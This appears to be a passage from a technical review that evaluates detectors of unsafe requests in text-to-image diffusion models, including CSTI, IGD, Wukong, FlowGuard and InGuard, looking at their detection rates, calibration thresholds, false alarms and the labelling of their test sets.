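Real generators are not additive, because in cross-attention the image determines how much each location takes from each word. Some information about the picture should therefore survive in $D_t$. Li and colleagues' comparison of statistics hints at this. The squared RMS equals the squared mean plus the variance across positions, so if the text shifted every position equally, the RMS would equal the absolute value of the mean. CSTI detected 85.9% of unsafe prompts with the mean alone, 82.6% with the RMS alone, and 94.5% with both. The gain from using both may come from differences across the picture, but a linear classifier could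 also benefit from the mean's absolute value.

Li and colleagues report no results for prompted activations alone, so the paper doesn't show what the subtraction contributes. They also don't fit a classifier to the encoded prompt using the same 400 examples. The three prompt-only detectors in their comparison averaged between 25% and 43%, but other researchers built those detectors with different data.

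Several results suggest that CSTI mostly detects unsafe content in the request, not in the picture. At step 5 alone, when the picture is still very noisy, it detected 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Li and colleagues say they want to catch unsafe requests whether or not the resulting picture is unsafe, so their test doesn't require the detector to distinguish requests that produce unsafe pictures from those that don't.

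The difference matters because many unsafe requests don't produce unsafe pictures. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran existing prompt collections through five newer generators. On Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image, only 11.2% of the tested MMA-Diffusion prompts produced a pornographic picture. CSTI flagged 92.9% of prompts from the same collection on the full Z-Image. If the two versions respond alike and the two tests used similar prompts, at least seven out of eight of the requests that CSTI stopped would not have produced pornographic pictures.

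Stopping such requests may be good policy, but a filter that reads the text could do it before generation starts. CSTI would still have an advantage if the generator's response to a disguised prompt is easier to recognise than the encoded prompt. Yang, Huang and colleagues found some evidence for this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for one kind of disguise. When they plotted encoded prompts in two dimensions, plain and disguised requests formed separate groups, but the model's noise predictions for the same requests largely overlapped.

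Judging requests alone can produce many false alarms. At its working thresholds, InGuard's prompt classifier, which uses the output of each generator's own text encoder, flagged 95% to 99% of the requests that led to unsafe pictures, but also 35% to 47% of those that led to safe ones.

To test whether CSTI uses information from the unfinished picture or only from the prompt, a researcher could generate many pictures from each borderline prompt and label each one safe or unsafe. If the detector's scores were no higher for the unsafe pictures than for the safe ones from the same prompt, it would be using only the prompt. A researcher could also train a second detector on the unprompted activations, which CSTI already records, to measure how well unsafe content can be detected from the unfinished picture without direct input from the text.

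### How the threshold behaves on new benign prompts

In actual use, nobody can choose the threshold by looking at the test results. Li and colleagues therefore also set one using 200 separate benign prompts. For a new request, let $k$ be the number of these calibration prompts that score at least as high. CSTI computes

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1+k}{201}$$

and flags the request if this is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the 200 calibration prompts score as high.

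The rule relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the new benign prompt and the calibration prompts could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new benign prompt is then equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. CSTI flags the top 15, so the expected false-positive rate is 15/201, or about 7.5%. This rate doesn't depend on how good the detector is, so even random scores would achieve it, though they would detect hardly any unsafe requests.

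The measured rates were different. The table's last column shows how far the benign test prompts' scores would have to shift from the calibration prompts' scores to produce each rate, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Steps used | Measured false-positive rate | Shift that would explain it, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.9% | +0.44 |
| 10 | 13.5% | +0.34 |
| 15 | 10.4% | +0.18 |
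| 5, 10 and 15 | 4.2% | −0.29 |

With 200 calibration prompts and 300 test prompts, the rate for a single detector would typically vary by about 2.4 percentage points by chance. The figures in the table are averages over the generators and concepts, so they should vary less, unless all the detectors share the same benign prompts. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 15.9%.

The lower false-positive rate with all three steps is more likely to come from calibration and test prompts that were not exchangeable than from the complementary information that Li and colleagues credit. Better information should raise the detection rate, not lower the false-positive rate below its nominal level. The combined score may have happened to be less sensitive to the difference between the two sets of prompts, or to shift in the direction that gives fewer false positives. A shift of less than half a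 standard deviation was enough to double the false-positive rate, even though both sets contained only benign prompts.

A company using such a detector would need calibration prompts that resemble its own users' requests, and would need to recalibrate when those requests change. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all benign prompts. If a tenth of them concern medical subjects and CSTI flags half of those, the overall false-positive rate could still be within 7.5%.

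A badly placed threshold can also make a detector miss most unsafe requests. Yang, Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool on plain prompts, half of them benign, and found an AUROC of 0.889 but an accuracy of only 57.5%. Li and colleagues compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, which avoids penalising a rival detector for a badly placed threshold.

### Harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones

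The hardest benign prompts are those that contain alarming words but ask for something harmless. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects such prompts to measure how often image generators refuse reasonable requests. A language model wrote the prompts, basing many on existing harmless questions, and the researchers removed any that it judged unsafe. From the rest, they kept those that another model often refused. A smaller version, OVERT-mini, has 200 prompts in each of nine categories.

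Li and colleagues used 200 of these 1,800 prompts to adapt every trainable detector and tested on the other 1,600. CSTI flagged 5.3% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DAG did about as well, flagging 7.8% and 8.1%. IGD flagged about 16% on both models, and a text classifier flagged 38.4%.

The researchers adapted CSTI before testing it on harmless look-alikes and give no figure for the original detector, so these results do not show that it transfers unchanged. They also don't report how many unsafe requests the adapted version caught. A detector can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer requests overall, so the false-alarm and detection rates have to come from the same version.

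Most of OVERT-mini also falls outside what CSTI is meant to detect, since only two of its nine categories, sexual content and violence, match CSTI's concepts. The others include privacy, copyright and discrimination. If the 200 adaptation prompts were drawn evenly from all nine categories, about 356 of the 1,600 test prompts belong to the two that match. At worst, if all the false alarms came from those prompts, the false-alarm rates for them would be about 24% and 37%. Separate results for each category would show the actual rates.

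Some of the prompts counted as false alarms may be unsafe. Cheng and colleagues had people check samples of the prompts that the language model labeled harmless, and the checkers agreed with more than 92% of the labels in every category. A few percent of these prompts could therefore be unsafe, which is not negligible compared with a false-positive rate of 5% to 8%.

### Detectors that read other intermediate states

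Other detectors look for unsafe content in the unfinished picture. FlowGuard, by Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, uses a simple linear formula to turn the compressed noisy image into a rough picture, blurs it to reduce the noise, and gives it to an image classifier. InGuard's second detector first estimates the finished picture. With the straight-line mixture $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and a network that predicts $\hat v \approx \epsilon - x_0$, the estimate is

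$$\hat x_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v.$$

InGuard's classifier takes a compressed version of this estimate as input. The text can still influence $\hat v$ directly, because the network computes it with the prompt. FlowGuard uses only the noisy image, so the prompt can affect it only indirectly, through that image.

The detectors also differ in their training and test prompts, and in whether their labels describe the request or the finished picture.

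| Detector | Fitted on | Tested on | Labels describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSTI | Plain concept examples and benign prompts | Eight plain and disguised collections; OVERT-mini after adaptation | Request |
| IGD | 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 COCO captions | Other I2P prompts, disguised prompts and COCO captions | Request |
| Wukong | About 5,300 prompts by a language model, plus COCO captions | New prompts of the same kind, I2P, CoPro (another collection) and disguised prompts | Picture |
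| FlowGuard | Prompts from one category, on five generators | The same category, including four new generators | Picture |
| InGuard | Prompts that a model wrote from real images | 10,000 new prompts of the same kind | Picture |

IGD is the most exposed to a shortcut, because it could do well by recognising any prompt that isn't a caption. All its benign prompts, in training and testing, are COCO captions, which are plain descriptions of photographs. Its unsafe training prompts come from users of image generators, who tend to write in a different style. The shortcut might explain why IGD did slightly better on disguised prompts (an AUROC of 0.981) than on plain ones (0.955), although it was trained only on plain ones. Its accuracy on plain prompts also fell from 91.0% at step 5 to 80.8% at step 15, before recovering to 90.3% at step 50, whereas a detector that relied only on the emerging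 picture should improve steadily.

The labels are another reason for doubt. Yang, Huang and colleagues label every I2P prompt as unsafe, but only 32% of the pictures that Liu and colleagues generated from I2P prompts were unsafe.

Wukong's labels describe individual pictures. Liu and colleagues generated ten pictures for each of 7,640 prompts, and 54% of the pictures were unsafe. About 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe picture, and on average about 60% of the pictures from those prompts were unsafe. Many prompts therefore produced both safe and unsafe pictures, which a detector that reads only the prompt cannot tell apart. Wukong reached an AUROC of 0.955 on new prompts of this kind, compared with 0.783 for the best text filter, though the text filters had not been trained on this dataset.

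Wukong's results across steps are further evidence that it uses the image. At the first step, when the image is pure noise, its AUROC was already above 0.7 on all three main datasets, much like a text filter's. It rose as the image formed and peaked within the first ten steps. The text was the same throughout, so most of the improvement probably came from the image. Scores for safe and unsafe images from the same prompt would test this more directly, but Liu and colleagues don't report them.

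Wukong transferred less well to other kinds of prompts. Its AUROC was 0.936 on CoPro, 0.877 on I2P, and between 0.834 and 0.918 on three sets of disguised prompts. Liu and colleagues used the same labelling method and generator for CoPro and I2P, so the change of prompts is the most likely cause of the drop on I2P.

FlowGuard's test prompts all came from a "toxicity" category, with no easy benign captions, and roughly half of the resulting pictures were unsafe. At step 20 of 50, the detector was 86% to 91% accurate on the generators used in training and 74% to 89% accurate on new ones. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, it missed about a third of the unsafe pictures, although more than 80% of its alarms were correct. The fixed threshold may have been too high for those two generators. FlowGuard fitted a new linear decoder for each generator but left the classifier unchanged, so the test mainly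 measured transfer between generators and doesn't show how well the detector works on other kinds of prompts.

InGuard's picture detector ran after 44% to 50% of the steps and nearly matched an image classifier that waited for the finished picture. Its score, which combines missed and false detections, was only 0.3 to 1.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues kept prompts derived from the same source image together in either the training or the test data, so the detector couldn't benefit from near-duplicates. But all the prompts came from the same process, so they did not test this detector on disguised prompts or on prompts from another source.

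The complete InGuard system, which can alter a risky prompt instead of rejecting it, disrupted only 2.6% to 4.5% of benign requests, counting just those where both the prompt and the original picture were safe. The figure excludes risky-sounding prompts that would have produced safe pictures, where checking the prompt and checking the picture lead to different decisions.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, use both sources of information but keep them separate. Their safety probe reads an estimate of the finished picture, and its training target is the score that existing safety checkers give to a decoded version of that estimate. A second network uses the probe's score to decide how strongly to intervene. To choose the direction of the intervention, the program compares two differences in predicted noise,

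$$\Delta^c = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),\qquad \Delta^u = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,u) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),$$

where $u$ is a prompt that names an unsafe concept. It weakens the prompt's effect only where the two differences have the same sign and the unsafe concept's effect is large enough to matter. If the subtraction removes most of the picture, that is an advantage here, because the program needs to isolate what the text is adding in order to take part of it away.
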